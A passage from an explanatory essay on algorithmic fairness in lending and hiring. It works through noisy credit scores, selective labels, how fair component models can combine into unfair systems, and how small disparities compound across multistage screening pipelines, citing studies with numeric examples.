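| 80% | 0 | 500 |
| 75% | 200 | 0 |
| 65% | 0 | 200 |
| 40% | 200 | 0 |
| **Approved** | **600** | **300** |
| **Approved and would repay** | **570** | **270** |

The two groups are equally creditworthy, and the lender applies one cut-off to everyone. Its score is also calibrated, meaning that its forecasts are correct on average. For example, 270 of the 300 people in group B with a 90% forecast would repay. But the lender has less evidence about group B, so its forecasts for that group stay closer to the overall rate of 80%, which is below the cut-off. As a result, group B's approval rate is half of group A's, an impact ratio of 0.5. Of the people who would repay, the lender approves 71% in group A and 34% in group B.

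Lowering group B's cut-off to 80% would raise its approvals to 800, but 16% of those borrowers would default, compared with 5% of group A's. The harm from the lender's lack of information would then fall on the lender instead of the applicants.

Noise hurts the group with thinner files when the decision-maker is choosy, as lenders often are with mortgages and employers are with popular jobs. A lenient cut-off can favour that group instead. If the lender used a cut-off of 60% for everyone, it would approve all 1,000 people from group B and only 800 from group A, because nobody in group B would look risky enough to refuse.

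Blattner and Nelson estimated the effect on US mortgages, where lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and over 50% of others. The random error in the credit score, measured by its standard deviation, was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants. If the score were as precise for them as for everyone else, their approval rate would rise by about eight percentage points, closing roughly half of the gap. Nearly half of the increase would come from fewer refusals of people whose true risk was acceptable. Minority applicants also had a higher average risk of default, so random error does not explain the whole gap.

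The lenders seem to have held minority and other applicants to much the same standard. Blattner and Nelson examined the extra loans that banks make in poorer areas shortly before regulators review their lending there, because these loans go to people the banks would otherwise narrowly refuse. Among these borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers defaulted, compared with 6.3% of the others. An auditor who looked only for prejudice in the lenders' decisions would find little wrong, even though noise in the score was keeping many creditworthy minority applicants from getting loans.

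### No outcomes for the people refused

A lender finds out whether someone will repay only by making the loan. If it refuses, its records will never show whether the refusal was a mistake. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because past decisions determine whose outcomes, or labels, are available.

The missing part of the record can be much larger than the recorded part. For the US online lender LendingClub in 2012, *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans with known outcomes and 337,277 refused applications. About 16% of the loans defaulted. If LendingClub had approved every applicant, the default rate could in principle have been anywhere from 2% (if everyone it refused had repaid) to 89% (if none of them had). Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about the people LendingClub refused.

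*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that demographic parity can still be measured when nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, because it depends only on decisions. Measuring equal opportunity requires knowing how many of the refused applicants were creditworthy, which lenders can't observe.

Default rates among approved borrowers can also mislead. In the last table, the lender used the same cut-off for both groups and refused most of the people in group B who would have repaid. Yet 10% of the borrowers it approved from group B would default, compared with 5% of those from group A, so the lender might conclude from its accounts that it had been too generous to group B. Coots and colleagues warn of this problem, known as inframarginality, and it is one reason they compared the profits on loans to each group.

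Selective labels can also make a fairness correction fail. In *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, Kallus and Zhou (2018) studied a standard correction for equal opportunity, which sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the same share of creditworthy people pass in every group. The lender has to choose these cut-offs using past borrowers, because they are the only people whose outcomes it knows.

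Suppose each group has 100 creditworthy applicants, one at every score from 1 to 100. In the past, the lender accepted applicants from group A who scored above 20, but required a score above 60 from group B. Its records therefore contain 80 creditworthy borrowers from group A and 40 from group B. It now sets cut-offs that would pass 75% of the creditworthy borrowers on record in each group. That means passing 60 of the 80 in group A, with a cut-off of 40, and 30 of the 40 in group B, with a cut-off of 70.

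According to the records, the lender has achieved equal opportunity. But it passes 60% of all creditworthy applicants in group A and only 30% of those in group B. Because the lender was harsh towards group B in the past, its records include only that group's strongest borrowers, and relying on those records raised the new cut-off.

Kallus and Zhou call the gap that remains residual unfairness, and they give a formula for it:

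remaining gap = Δ(A) − Δ(B)

For each group, Δ is the refusal rate for creditworthy people in the records minus the true refusal rate for creditworthy people among all applicants. In the example, Δ(A) is 25% − 40%, or −15 points, and Δ(B) is 25% − 70%, or −45 points, so the remaining gap is 30 points. If past screening had distorted the records equally for both groups, the two terms would cancel and the correction would work. Kallus and Zhou prove that when past decision-makers gave one group less benefit of the doubt, the correction can disadvantage that group again, and they give conditions under which it must.

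They also tested the idea on records of New York City's stop-and-frisk policy, under which police stopped and searched pedestrians. They trained a model to predict whether a suspect was carrying a weapon and adjusted it so that it would wrongly target 11% of the innocent people in each racial group in the records. They then estimated that, across the city's whole population, it would wrongly target 11% of innocent white people, 14% of innocent Black people, 15% of innocent Black Hispanic people and 20% of innocent white Hispanic people. They assumed that the people police stopped were otherwise similar to people of the same race in the same precinct whom police did not stop. That is doubtful because officers chose whom to stop, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general result.

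For lenders, Kallus and Zhou propose reweighting. If a lender approved one in four applicants of a certain kind, each borrower of that kind counts four times, to stand in for the three whom the lender refused. This requires the lender to have kept the applications it refused and to have based its decisions only on information in the applications. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the second condition fails, where staff may override a good score and reject someone because of a court judgment that is not in the model's data. Reweighting also cannot help with kinds of applicants the lender never approved. In the example above, the records contain no one from group B with a score of 60 or less, so there is nobody to count more heavily.

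### Would more representative data help?

Companies with a biased model are usually advised to collect more representative data. This helps when a group is scarce in the training data, as in face analysis, but not when the model is trained to predict the wrong target. The manufacturer of the health program had a national dataset of 3.7 million patients, and it contained the same bias as the records of one hospital. Similarly, an employer that gathers more ratings from the same managers will only predict those managers' opinions more accurately.

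When credit files are thin, lenders need more information about each applicant, and many now use alternative data from outside the traditional credit file, such as rent payments. The lender in Gillis's example approved more applicants when it used such data. But payday-loan records did not narrow the accuracy gap that Blattner and Nelson measured. The platform that Coots and colleagues audited also used non-traditional data, and it still misjudged the risk of women and Black borrowers.

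Information beyond the credit score can help. Blattner and Nelson estimate that if mortgage lenders ignored everything except the score, the gap between groups in mistaken refusals would grow. It is therefore useful to check whether a new source of data improves predictions for people with thin files in particular. A source that improves predictions mostly for people with long files could raise a model's overall accuracy and still widen the gap.

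The most direct way to find out how refused applicants would have done is to lend to some of them. Kozodoi and colleagues had data from a lender that had approved a random sample of applications, including some from people its model would normally have rejected, so their test group represented everyone who applied. Such samples are rare, and most earlier studies had tested their methods on accepted borrowers. Kozodoi and colleagues found this misleading, because a model usually looks better on accepted borrowers than it will on the full range of applicants.

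They also tested a cheaper approach called reject inference, in which the lender guesses the outcomes of refused applicants and adds them to the training data. The improvement was modest. If the guesses come from a model trained on accepted borrowers, any mistakes in that model carry over into the new data. They had more success with a method that corrects how a model is evaluated instead of how it is trained. Using it to choose how many applicants to accept could raise profits by about 8%.

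Kozodoi and colleagues focused on accuracy and profit. A lender that wanted to compare groups would need enough random loans in each one. If only 25 people from a small group get such a loan, and each has an even chance of repaying, luck alone can easily shift the observed repayment rate by ten percentage points. Ferrara recommends calculating the smallest disparity that a test could detect in a group of a given size. Finding no disparity is not evidence of fairness if the sample is too small to detect a serious one.

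An employer can try something similar by interviewing a random sample of the applicants its screener rejects. An interview costs less than a bad loan, but it produces another opinion, not a record of the applicant's work. To learn how these applicants would perform, the employer would have to hire some of them.

Random approvals can correct a score that is wrong about a group, but they help much less when the score is only noisy. Suppose the lender in the table of forecasts lends to 100 randomly chosen people from the 500 in group B with an 80% forecast. About 80 of them will repay, as the score predicted. The lender will lose money on the other 20 and have no reason to change its cut-off.

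The 80 who repaid, however, will now have a successful loan on their credit files. Blattner and Nelson suggest that unequal access to credit can perpetuate itself, because people who cannot borrow today have less information in their files when they next apply. The experiment would have broken this cycle for those 80 people, although the next lender they approach might benefit instead of the one that took the risk.

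## Combining the scores of fair models

Lenders and employers often combine several scores. A lender may require both a good credit score and a steady income, or multiply an applicant's chance of repaying by the profit on the loan. An employer may add up test results. Scores that each treat two groups equally can treat them unequally when combined, as with the résumé screener and skills test that passed the same men but different women. This can happen even if nobody used a proxy variable or a faulty record.

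### Passing two tests

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and considers only those who pass both a skills test and a reasoning test.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the skills test | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| Pass the reasoning test | 500 | 500 | 1.0 |
| **Pass both** | **500** | **250** | **0.5** |

In group A, the same people pass both tests. In group B, the results are independent, so someone who passes the skills test is no more likely than anyone else to pass the reasoning test. Half of the 500 people who pass the skills test therefore fail the reasoning test. Many people would assume that two different tests are independent, so group B is not an odd case.

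The share of a group that passes both tests is

p₁ × p₂ + c

where p₁ and p₂ are the pass rates and c is the covariance of the two results. It is positive when the same people tend to pass both tests, and negative when people who pass one tend to fail the other. In group A the sum is 0.25 + 0.25, and in group B it is 0.25 + 0. An auditor who examines one test at a time learns p₁ or p₂ but never c. To find c, someone has to match the two sets of results person by person, separately for each group.

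Equal opportunity fails in the same way. If all 2,000 applicants could do the job, each test would pass qualified people at equal rates, but the two tests together would not. Individual fairness can fail even when c is zero. If two applicants are 0.1 apart and have a 90% and an 80% chance of passing each test, each test alone is fair. Their chances of passing both are 81% and 64%, a gap of 0.17, which is larger than the distance between them.

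The covariance can differ between groups for innocent reasons. Dwork and Ilvento describe two groups. Everyone in the first has medium ability and a 75% chance of success. Half of the second are strong and always succeed, and the other half are weak and succeed half the time. They use the example to study cases where one success out of two is enough, but it also applies when both are required. In each group, 75% of people pass a single test. When people must pass two tests, 56% of the medium group and 63% of the mixed group do so. The mixed group's rate is higher because its strong members pass every time.

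Noise could have a similar effect. Two credit scores will probably agree more about people with long credit files than about people with short ones. A lender that requires applicants to pass both would then refuse people with short files more often, even if each score alone approved the two groups at the same rate.

The trouble comes from requiring each person to pass both tests. *On Fairness, Diversity and Randomness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Grgić-Hlača, Zafar and colleagues, 2017) studies what happens when a random draw decides which of several models judges each person. If every model selects the groups at equal rates, the whole arrangement does too, because its selection rate for each group is an average of the models' rates and does not depend on c. An employer that sends each application to one randomly chosen recruiter gets the same guarantee. The guarantee also covers equal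 opportunity, but it does not cover the share of selected people who turn out to be qualified, because each model selects a different set of people.

If the employer in the table gave each applicant one of the two tests at random, it would pass about 500 people from each group. But half the applicants in group A would be certain to pass and half certain to fail, while for 500 people in group B the result would depend on which test they got. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues point out that the usual measures ignore how a group's chances are spread among its members.

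### Four books

Many recommendation systems multiply the predictions of several models, which different teams may have built. *Practical Compositional Fairness* (Wang, Thain and colleagues, 2021), a study from Google, gives the example of a site that ranks books by the rating it expects from each user. The site multiplies the chance that the user clicks on a book by the rating the user would give after clicking.

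| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating after a click | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| **Product** | **0.04** | **0.04** | **0.06** | **0.06** |

Ranking the books by either prediction alone puts a book by a non-white author first, the two books by white authors next, and the other book by a non-white author last, so each group has one book in the top half. Ranking them by the product of the two predictions puts both books by white authors above both books by non-white authors.

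All four pairs of predictions add up to 0.5, but the books by non-white authors each have one high prediction and one low one, which gives a smaller product. If the site had added the predictions, the books would have tied. The rule for combining scores is therefore a component too, although perhaps no team thinks of it as theirs. But addition isn't safe in general. The employer with two tests would get exactly the same unequal result if it awarded one point for each pass and required two points.

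A measure that accounts for what users want would not help either. Wang and colleagues also consider pairwise accuracy, which is similar to equal opportunity. It measures how often the system ranks an item the user clicked above an item from the other group that the user did not click. In their second example, each of two models gives the clicked items in both groups scores of 1 and 4, and the unclicked items scores of 2 and 3, so pairwise accuracy is 50% for both groups in both models.

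In group A, however, each clicked item gets a 1 from one model and a 4 from the other, so both products are 4, below the 6 that every unclicked item gets. In group B, the models give each clicked item the same score, so the products are 1 and 16. Accuracy is now 0% for clicked items from group A and still 50% for those from group B. The difference again comes from how the two models' scores are paired, since each model's scores match across groups.

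### When fairness survives

Wang and colleagues also proved that fairness carries over under certain conditions. Their theorem concerns a ranking in which all that matters is whether someone lands in the top or bottom half. A score is then fair if the two groups have the same median, because half of each group lands in the top half. The theorem uses logarithms of the scores because multiplying scores is the same as adding their logarithms.

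The condition is symmetry. Within each group, each log-score must be spread evenly on either side of its middle, as a bell curve is, and so must the sum of the two. The proof then takes three steps:

1. In a symmetric distribution the median equals the mean, so groups with equal medians on each score also have equal means.
2. Means add up, however the two scores are correlated, so the groups have equal means on the combined score.
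3. The combined score is symmetric too, so equal means imply equal medians.

The median of a sum is not generally the sum of the medians, so the proof has to use means. The four books don't meet the theorem's starting condition, because the two groups' midpoints differ on the logarithmic scale even before any scores are multiplied. The midpoint of each group's predictions is 0.25 on the ordinary scale, but on the logarithmic scale it corresponds to 0.20 for the non-white authors and about 0.245 for the white authors.

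The theorem's guarantee of equal medians is usually not enough for an employer. If the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants, the group with the wider spread of combined scores will fill most of the places. The spread depends on how the scores are correlated. A group whose members tend to do well on both scores or badly on both will have more people at the very top and very bottom.

### Repairing each score separately

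Wang and colleagues then tested whether making each component fair would make real and simulated systems fair. They ranked the members of each group by their score on a component, then gave the highest-ranked member of group B the score of the highest-ranked member of group A, and so on down the list. This adjustment gives both groups the same set of scores on that component and keeps everybody's rank within their own group. It cannot change which members of group B do well on both components.

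They measured the result by exposure, which falls with position, so tenth place gets 22% as much as first. The exposure gap is the difference between the two groups' total exposure divided by their sum. It is 0 if the groups get equal exposure and 1 if one group gets all of it.

| | No repair | Best single repair | All components repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent scores (simulated) | 0.528 | 0.371 | About 0 |
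| Two scores, anti-correlated in group B (simulated) | 0.540 | 0.464 | 0.252 |
| Four scores from German credit data | 0.216 | 0.170 | 0.071 |

When the scores were independent, repairing both components worked. In the second simulation, members of group B who did well on one score tended to do badly on the other, and nearly half of the gap remained after the repair.

High and low scores offset each other in group B, so after the repair its combined scores were about a third less spread out than group A's. About half of group B would still reach the top half, but few of its members would reach the highest ranks, which get the most exposure. This difference in spread explains the result better than Wang and colleagues' claim that the anti-correlation broke the symmetry condition. Their claim seems doubtful because the bell curves they used should still be roughly symmetric when combined.

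The German credit result is encouraging but somewhat artificial. The dataset describes 1,000 bank customers, and the researchers invented a score by multiplying each person's loan amount, age, number of existing loans and number of dependants. No lender would rank people this way. Still, the result shows that separate repairs can remove about two-thirds of a gap between men and women in some real data.

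The most realistic test used a large commercial recommender system that combines one prediction of clicks with two of user satisfaction. Its pairwise accuracy was 59% for one group and 74% for the other, a gap of 15.5 percentage points before rounding. In a simulation, repairing one component reduced the gap to between 7.4 and 12.6 points, depending on the component and the method. Repairing all three reduced it to about 2.2 points.

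One of the methods reduced every component's own gap to zero, so the remaining gap of 0.022 came entirely from combining the components. This method raised the worse-off group to 76% and left the other at 74%, while another raised the worse-off group to 68% but lowered the other to 65%.

These simulations altered stored predictions, sometimes using knowledge of what people had clicked, which no live system has in advance. So the researchers also retrained the models with a penalty for unfairness. Retraining one model left a gap of 0.067 to 0.088, and retraining all three independently left a gap of 0.013.

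Although the worst case is bad, separate repairs removed most of the gap in both sets of real data, so teams that cannot coordinate still have good reason to fix their own models. How far this applies to hiring and lending is less certain. The recommender's components were mostly correlated, which makes it easier for fairness to carry over to the whole system, and a recommender has no strict cut-off like the employer's two tests. An employer's tests could each be fair and still produce an impact ratio of 0.5 together, as in the first table, and separate repairs would not help because neither test would need repair.

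### Averages and votes

Developers also combine models that all predict the same thing, either by averaging their predictions or by taking a majority vote. They do this because the group, called an ensemble, is usually more accurate than any one model in it.

Suppose three models vote on applicants, and each recognises 60% of the qualified people in both groups. If the models make the same mistakes about group A, the majority also recognises 60%. If their mistakes about group B are independent, the majority recognises 65%, because two correct models can outvote one that is wrong. The vote therefore violates equal opportunity even though each model satisfies it. When each model recognises fewer than half of a group's qualified people, independent mistakes make the majority worse than a single model. For example, if each recognises 40%, the majority recognises only 35%.

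Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, found this kind of effect in neural networks that analyse faces and chest scans. In one task, the networks judged from a photograph whether someone was at least 40. Averaging ten networks raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points, but widened the gap between men's and women's rates of positive predictions by the same amount. The averaged model correctly identified more of the actual positives among men but no more among women.

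They traced the effect to how much the networks disagreed about each group, because averaging can correct a mistake only if some of the networks did not make it. The effect was smaller in most of their 15 tasks, and in some the average was fairer than the individual networks. The gap grew mostly where the individual networks were already unfair. Setting a separate cut-off on the average for each group brought the gap back to its earlier level without losing accuracy, although a US lender could not legally set cut-offs by race or sex.

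Majority voting better preserves a weaker guarantee, that at least a given share of the true cases in each group will be found. *OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) proved that if every model meets this minimum, the majority vote will too, provided that the models are more often confidently right than confidently wrong about each group. If their mistakes are independent, a minimum above 50% ensures that this condition holds. Voting preserves equal opportunity only within loose limits, because it may help one group more than another.

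Rystrøm and colleagues find such a gap less worrying because it arises when a group does better than expected rather than worse. This argument is persuasive in medical imaging, their subject, where finding a disease in one patient takes nothing from another. It is less persuasive in hiring, where an employer with ten vacancies can hire more applicants from one group only by hiring fewer from others.

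The method of combining predictions also affects fairness. *Towards Understanding Fairness and its Composition in Ensemble Machine Learning* (Gohar, Biswas and Rajan, 2022) examined 168 ensembles that programmers had shared online. One predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The gap between men and women in favourable predictions was 7 percentage points when its four members voted yes or no, but 14 points when the program averaged their probabilities. One member, a decision tree, was less fair than the rest and dominated the average because it gave only probabilities of 0 or 1. In another ensemble, averaging was fairer than voting.

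Some systems keep adjusting how much weight they give each model as results come in. Equalized odds requires qualified people to receive favourable decisions at the same rate in every group, and likewise for unqualified people. *On preserving non-discrimination when combining expert advice* (2018) proves that no such system can always preserve equalized odds while performing about as well as the better model, even with only two models that both meet this standard and two groups of equal size with equal shares of qualified people. A system can preserve equal overall error rates, but only by adjusting the weights separately for each group, so it would again have to know everyone's group.

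### Biases that cancel

Suppose an employer adds a test score to an interview score. Group A averages five points more on the test and group B averages five more in the interview, so their totals are equal. The test team then finds and removes the bias in the test. Group B is now five points ahead overall, so correcting the test has made the employer's hiring less fair. Wang and colleagues warn of this case.

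Something similar can happen during data preparation. Biswas and Rajan (2021), in *Fair Preprocessing*, took 37 programs that programmers or researchers had written for five public datasets, removed one preparation step at a time, and recorded whose predictions changed. One program compressed the German credit data and selected the six most informative inputs before judging credit risk. It gave women favourable predictions 0.5 percentage points more often than men. Without those two steps, it favoured men by 11.7 points. Selecting the inputs favoured women and had been offsetting a bias against them elsewhere. A developer who tested that step alone might have removed it for being biased.

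The balance came with lower accuracy. The two programs that used this pair of steps were right 64% and 66% of the time, compared with 72% to 74% for most of the others on the same data. The dataset is also small, and Biswas and Rajan found that fairness measurements on it varied a good deal from run to run.

In most of the programs for a large US census dataset, however, there was no such offset, and a step that favoured one group moved the final predictions in that group's favour. This agrees with the Google results and makes testing individual steps worthwhile. For example, deleting every record with a missing value tended to add bias, because records about minorities often have more gaps. Filling the gaps with typical values was fairer, and rescaling the numbers was mostly harmless.

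Biswas and Rajan suggest offsetting the bias of one step by choosing a later step that is biased in the opposite direction. In one test on the German data, discarding some records to balance the outcomes favoured men. Of the seven rescaling methods they tried as the next step, the one that most favoured women reduced the bias most.

Keeping the two biases in balance is difficult. The same rescaling method favoured one sex in one program for the German data and the other sex in a second program that used a different kind of model. A developer who replaced the model could therefore turn the rescaling step from a correction into a second bias without changing the step itself.

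## Screening applicants in successive stages

The employer in the last section gave both its tests to everyone, which few employers have the resources to do. *Algorithmic Hiring and Diversity* (Parasurama and Ipeirotis, 2025) analyzes the records of about 799,000 applicants for 3,608 jobs at eight US technology companies. The average job attracted 233 applicants. About 36 got past the first screening, seven got past the first interview, and two received offers. Computer scientists use the term "pipeline" for a series of stages in which only those who pass one reach the next.

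### How small gaps multiply

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to an employer that screens applicants in three stages. At each stage, 50% of the remaining applicants from group A pass, compared with 42.5% of those from group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio of this stage | Impact ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apply | 1,000 | 1,000 | | |
| Pass the résumé screen | 500 | 425 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
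| Pass the skills test | 250 | 181 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| **Pass the interview** | **125** | **77** | **0.85** | **0.61** |

Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the pipeline as a whole falls well short of it. The employer's legal position may therefore depend on whether the law applies to the individual stages or to the final result.

A group's final selection rate is the product of its pass rates at each stage, p₁ × p₂ × p₃, so the final impact ratio is the product of the stages' ratios. This holds even when the tests are correlated, because each rate counts only the people who reached that stage. If every stage has the same ratio, keeping the final ratio at 0.8 or above requires at least 0.93 at each of three stages, or 0.96 at each of five. Gaps that small are very hard to detect late in a pipeline. When seven finalists compete for two offers, nobody can distinguish a ratio of 0.93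 from chance without combining the results of many vacancies.

Gaps compound like this only if the stages favour the same group. One reason they might is that an evaluator who judges people at two stages brings the same bias to both (Arbuzov, 2026, *Decision System Engineering*).

Records from Barcelona Activa, a city agency that shortlists candidates for local employers, suggest that disparities can compound across stages. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy. The agency shortlisted candidates from other EU countries at 0.565 times the rate for Spanish candidates, and forwarded them to employers at 0.386 times the Spanish rate. If everyone forwarded came from a shortlist, the ratio for the forwarding stage alone was about 0.68. Galdón-Clavell treats the finding as tentative because 14.5% of the records lack a country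 of origin and none include language skills or qualifications.

The same audit found smaller age gaps in hiring than in shortlisting, so a pipeline can also narrow a gap. In the agency's first stage, a vendor's software searches the database and returns matching profiles. Nobody recorded who was left out, so this stage cannot be assessed and the product across stages is missing one factor.

### When fair stages do add up

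If the ratio is exactly 1 at every stage, the product is also 1. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov, Arvanitakis and colleagues, 2019) calls a pipeline locally fair if, at every stage, the same share of each group's remaining applicants passes. It calls a pipeline globally fair if the groups' final selection rates are equal, even if their pass rates differ at individual stages. The paper proves that local fairness guarantees global fairness under demographic parity, and also under equal opportunity if every stage uses the same definition of "qualified".

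So if every stage of a pipeline passed its fairness test and the final rates are still unequal, the tests must have been flawed. They may have allowed small gaps that multiplied across stages, as in the table. The stages may have used different definitions of "qualified." Or someone may have tested a stage on people other than those who reach it.

The skills and reasoning tests in the previous section show how the last of these can happen. If the employer gives them one after the other, 500 people from each group reach the reasoning test, and it passes all 500 from group A but only 250 from group B. The reasoning test's impact ratio is 1 among all applicants but 0.5 among the people who take it. A vendor that tested its product on the general public would report a ratio of 1 in good faith.

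Checking a late stage only on applicants who passed the earlier stages doesn't show that it is fair to all applicants. For this reason, *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data* (2023) treats records from later stages as biased training data. If an employer replaces its résumé screener, different people will reach the interview, and the old check on the interview may no longer apply.

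### Qualified for the interview or for the job

The team behind a résumé-screening system may define a qualified applicant as someone with a strong résumé, while the interviewers want someone who can do the job. *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Strauss and colleagues, 2017) describes an applicant who has the skills for the job but has a poor résumé because nobody showed them how to write one.

Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people who can do the job. Of these, 80 in group A have strong résumés, but only 40 in group B do.

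| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Can do the job | 100 | 100 |
| Can do the job and have a strong résumé | 80 | 40 |
| Pass the screener (90% of those with strong résumés) | 72 | 36 |
| **Get the job (half of those interviewed)** | **36** | **18** |

The screener and the interviewers each satisfy equal opportunity under their own definition of a qualified applicant. The screener, for example, passes 90% of people with strong résumés in each group. Yet a capable person from group B is half as likely to be hired as a capable person from group A.

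Bower and colleagues proved a more general version of the multiplication rule. If qualified members of a minority pass the first stage at 1 + ε times the majority's rate, and the second at 1 + δ times, they pass both stages at (1 + ε)(1 + δ) times the majority's rate. The proof requires "qualified" to mean "able to do the job" at both stages. They admit this is awkward, because it means evaluating the first stage by an ability that only the last stage measures.

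A single employer that runs every stage can at least try to meet this condition. This is much harder for an outside vendor that never learns how the people it passed did at work. Even the employer doesn't learn how the people its screener rejected would have done, which is the problem of selective labels again.

### Repairing one stage at another

In theory, an employer can correct a bias at any stage. Bower and colleagues give the example of a company that has 90 majority applicants and 10 equally qualified minority applicants, interviews 20 of them, and hires two. If it treats everyone alike, it hires 0.2 minority applicants on average. If it makes minority applicants three times as likely as majority applicants to get an interview, the average rises to 0.5. It also rises to 0.5 if the company instead makes minority interviewees three times as likely as majority interviewees to be hired.

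In practice, a later stage often cannot correct a disparity created by an earlier one, because only the applicants who passed the earlier stage reach it. Suppose a screener passes 500 of 1,000 applicants from group A but only 100 of 1,000 from group B, and the employer then hires 125 people from group A. Even if the employer also hired all 100 remaining applicants from group B, regardless of ability, while rejecting three in four of those remaining from group A, the impact ratio would be only 0.8. The capable applicants from group B whom the screener rejected would still not be hired.

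Many companies therefore intervene early, for example by requiring equal numbers of men and women on the shortlist. Parasurama and Ipeirotis used hiring records to simulate this rule for jobs where women were a minority of applicants. The simulated hiring managers had no bias against women and applied the same standard to everyone. Women made up 31% of applicants, 50% of the shortlist and 41% of the finalists. In engineering and technical jobs, the figures were 23%, 50% and 36%.

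Women's share falls again because the screener and the manager partly select for the same qualities. Women make up under a third of the applicants, so to fill half the shortlist with them, the screener has to accept women with lower scores than the men it accepts. A manager who values the same qualities will then rate those women lower on average. The shortlist's balance would carry through to the finalists if the screener's and manager's scores were unrelated, but would have no effect on who became a finalist if the scores were identical. The average correlation between the scores was 0.43, and it tended to be higher in technical jobs, perhaps because résumés show technical skills more clearly.

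An auditor who looked only at the manager's stage would probably blame the manager. Going by the averages, women on the shortlist became finalists at about 0.7 times the rate of men, which fails the four-fifths rule. Yet over the whole process, female applicants were about 1.5 times as likely as male applicants to become finalists. Both figures arose even though the manager held women and men to the same standard.

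Parasurama and Ipeirotis propose "complementary screening", in which the algorithm still shortlists equal numbers of men and women but picks them so that the manager is likely to rate the two groups similarly. In their simulations, this produced the most diverse hires of the seven methods they compared, with little loss of quality. The quality result is less convincing than the diversity result because the records contained no measure of job performance, so the researchers had to invent one. They also assumed that managers would not change how they judged women after learning of the rule.

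### The price of fairness at every stage

Local fairness guarantees a fair final result, but it can force an employer to make worse choices. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply for a job, and 20 in each group would be good at it. The employer can interview 100 people and will hire 20 from each group. Résumés show exactly who is good in group A but nothing about who is good in group B. Interviews show exactly who is good in both groups.

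| | Interviewed from A | Interviewed from B | Good people found | Share of the 40 hires who are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates only at the end | 20 | 80 | 20 + 16 | 90% |
| Equal rates at every stage | 50 | 50 | 20 + 10 | 75% |

The employer does better if it gives most of its interviews to the group whose résumés are uninformative. Precision is the share of selected people who are good. Emelianov and colleagues define the price of local fairness as the best precision a globally fair pipeline can achieve, divided by the best a locally fair one can achieve. Here it is 90 divided by 75, or 1.2.

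They tested many two-stage pipelines built from three public datasets about income, criminal defendants and credit, with 30% of people selected in the end. In the results they report, the best globally fair pipeline was at most 1.6 times as precise as the best locally fair one. At that ratio, if 80% of the people selected by the globally fair pipeline were good, only 50% of those selected by the locally fair one would be. They describe this as a 60% reduction in precision, but it is a 37.5% reduction, because 50 is 62.5% of 80.

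The loss was usually much smaller than that. But the pipelines were artificial. The researchers split six simplified features of each person between two imaginary stages and assumed that the employer knew exactly how those features related to the outcome. The figure of 1.6 therefore shows that the loss can be large, but it doesn't show how much a typical employer would lose.

A globally fair pipeline can also be very unfair midway. In the example, 80% of group B gets an interview but only 20% of group A does, a gap of 60 percentage points. Emelianov and colleagues also found gaps of up to about 60 points after the first stage. The largest gap tended to be smaller when the first stage had no information about group membership. However, if the second stage had that information, requiring local fairness reduced the quality of the selection more, because the second stage could then not compensate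 for the first.

A gap between groups at an intermediate stage matters more when passing that stage is valuable in itself. The 80 people in group A who miss an interview lose little, because they would not have got the job. If the stage is instead a temporary contract that may become permanent, people who miss it lose wages even if they would not have been kept on.

In *Multi Stage Screening*, Blum, Stangl and Vakilian (2022) reached the seemingly opposite conclusion that requiring equal opportunity at every stage doesn't reduce precision at all. In their model the tests are fixed, and the employer decides only who moves on after each result. If every qualified person in group A passes a test but only 80% of those in group B do, the employer can advance a random 80% of the people who pass from group A and everyone who passes from group B. Because the selection is random, it doesn't change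 the share of qualified people among those who advance from group A, so precision doesn't fall. However, the employer loses some qualified people.

One of their examples shows how large that loss can be. The first test recognises 75% of qualified people in group A and rejects everyone unqualified, but its results for group B are random. The second test does the same with the groups reversed. An employer that needs equal opportunity only at the end can judge each group by the test that works for it and find 75% of the qualified people in both. If the employer needs equality at each stage and still wants to hire no one unqualified, the first stage must reject a quarter of group B's qualified people to match group A, and the second must reject a quarter of group A's remaining qualified people to match group B. The employer then finds only 56% of the qualified people in each group.

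The two results are compatible. In the model of Emelianov and colleagues, the employer has to fill a fixed number of places, so it must replace every good applicant it loses with a worse one. In the model of Blum and colleagues, the employer can hire fewer people instead. Local fairness therefore probably hurts an employer with many good applicants less than one that struggles to fill its vacancies.

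A stricter standard can make screening much less effective. Equalized odds also requires unqualified people to pass at equal rates across groups. If the employer in the example must satisfy it at each stage, the employer has to ignore both tests and let everyone through.

These policies treat people differently according to their group. Blum and colleagues found that an employer forbidden to do this may have to bypass all of its tests to achieve equal opportunity. In *Efficient Candidate Screening Under Multiple Tests and Implications for Fairness*, Cohen, Lipton and Mansour (2020) considered tests that are noisier for one group, as credit scores are for people with short credit histories. Using the same number of tests and the same decision rule for both groups then cannot produce the same outcomes. Giving more tests to the group with noisier results can equalise the error rates, but its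 members then have to take more tests for the same job.

### Who else got through

In all these examples, a person's result depends only on that person. But employers often compare each person with the others who passed the previous stage. In *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020) consider a company that hires a team and later promotes its best member. They use the word "cohort" for the people who pass a stage together.

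In one example, a company that has had trouble keeping minority staff puts its most talented minority recruits on the same team so they can support each other, and spreads its most talented majority recruits across the other teams. Suppose there are four equally talented recruits from each group, and each team promotes its best member. The four majority recruits are each the best on their team, so all four are promoted. The four minority recruits compete for one promotion, so each has a 25% chance.

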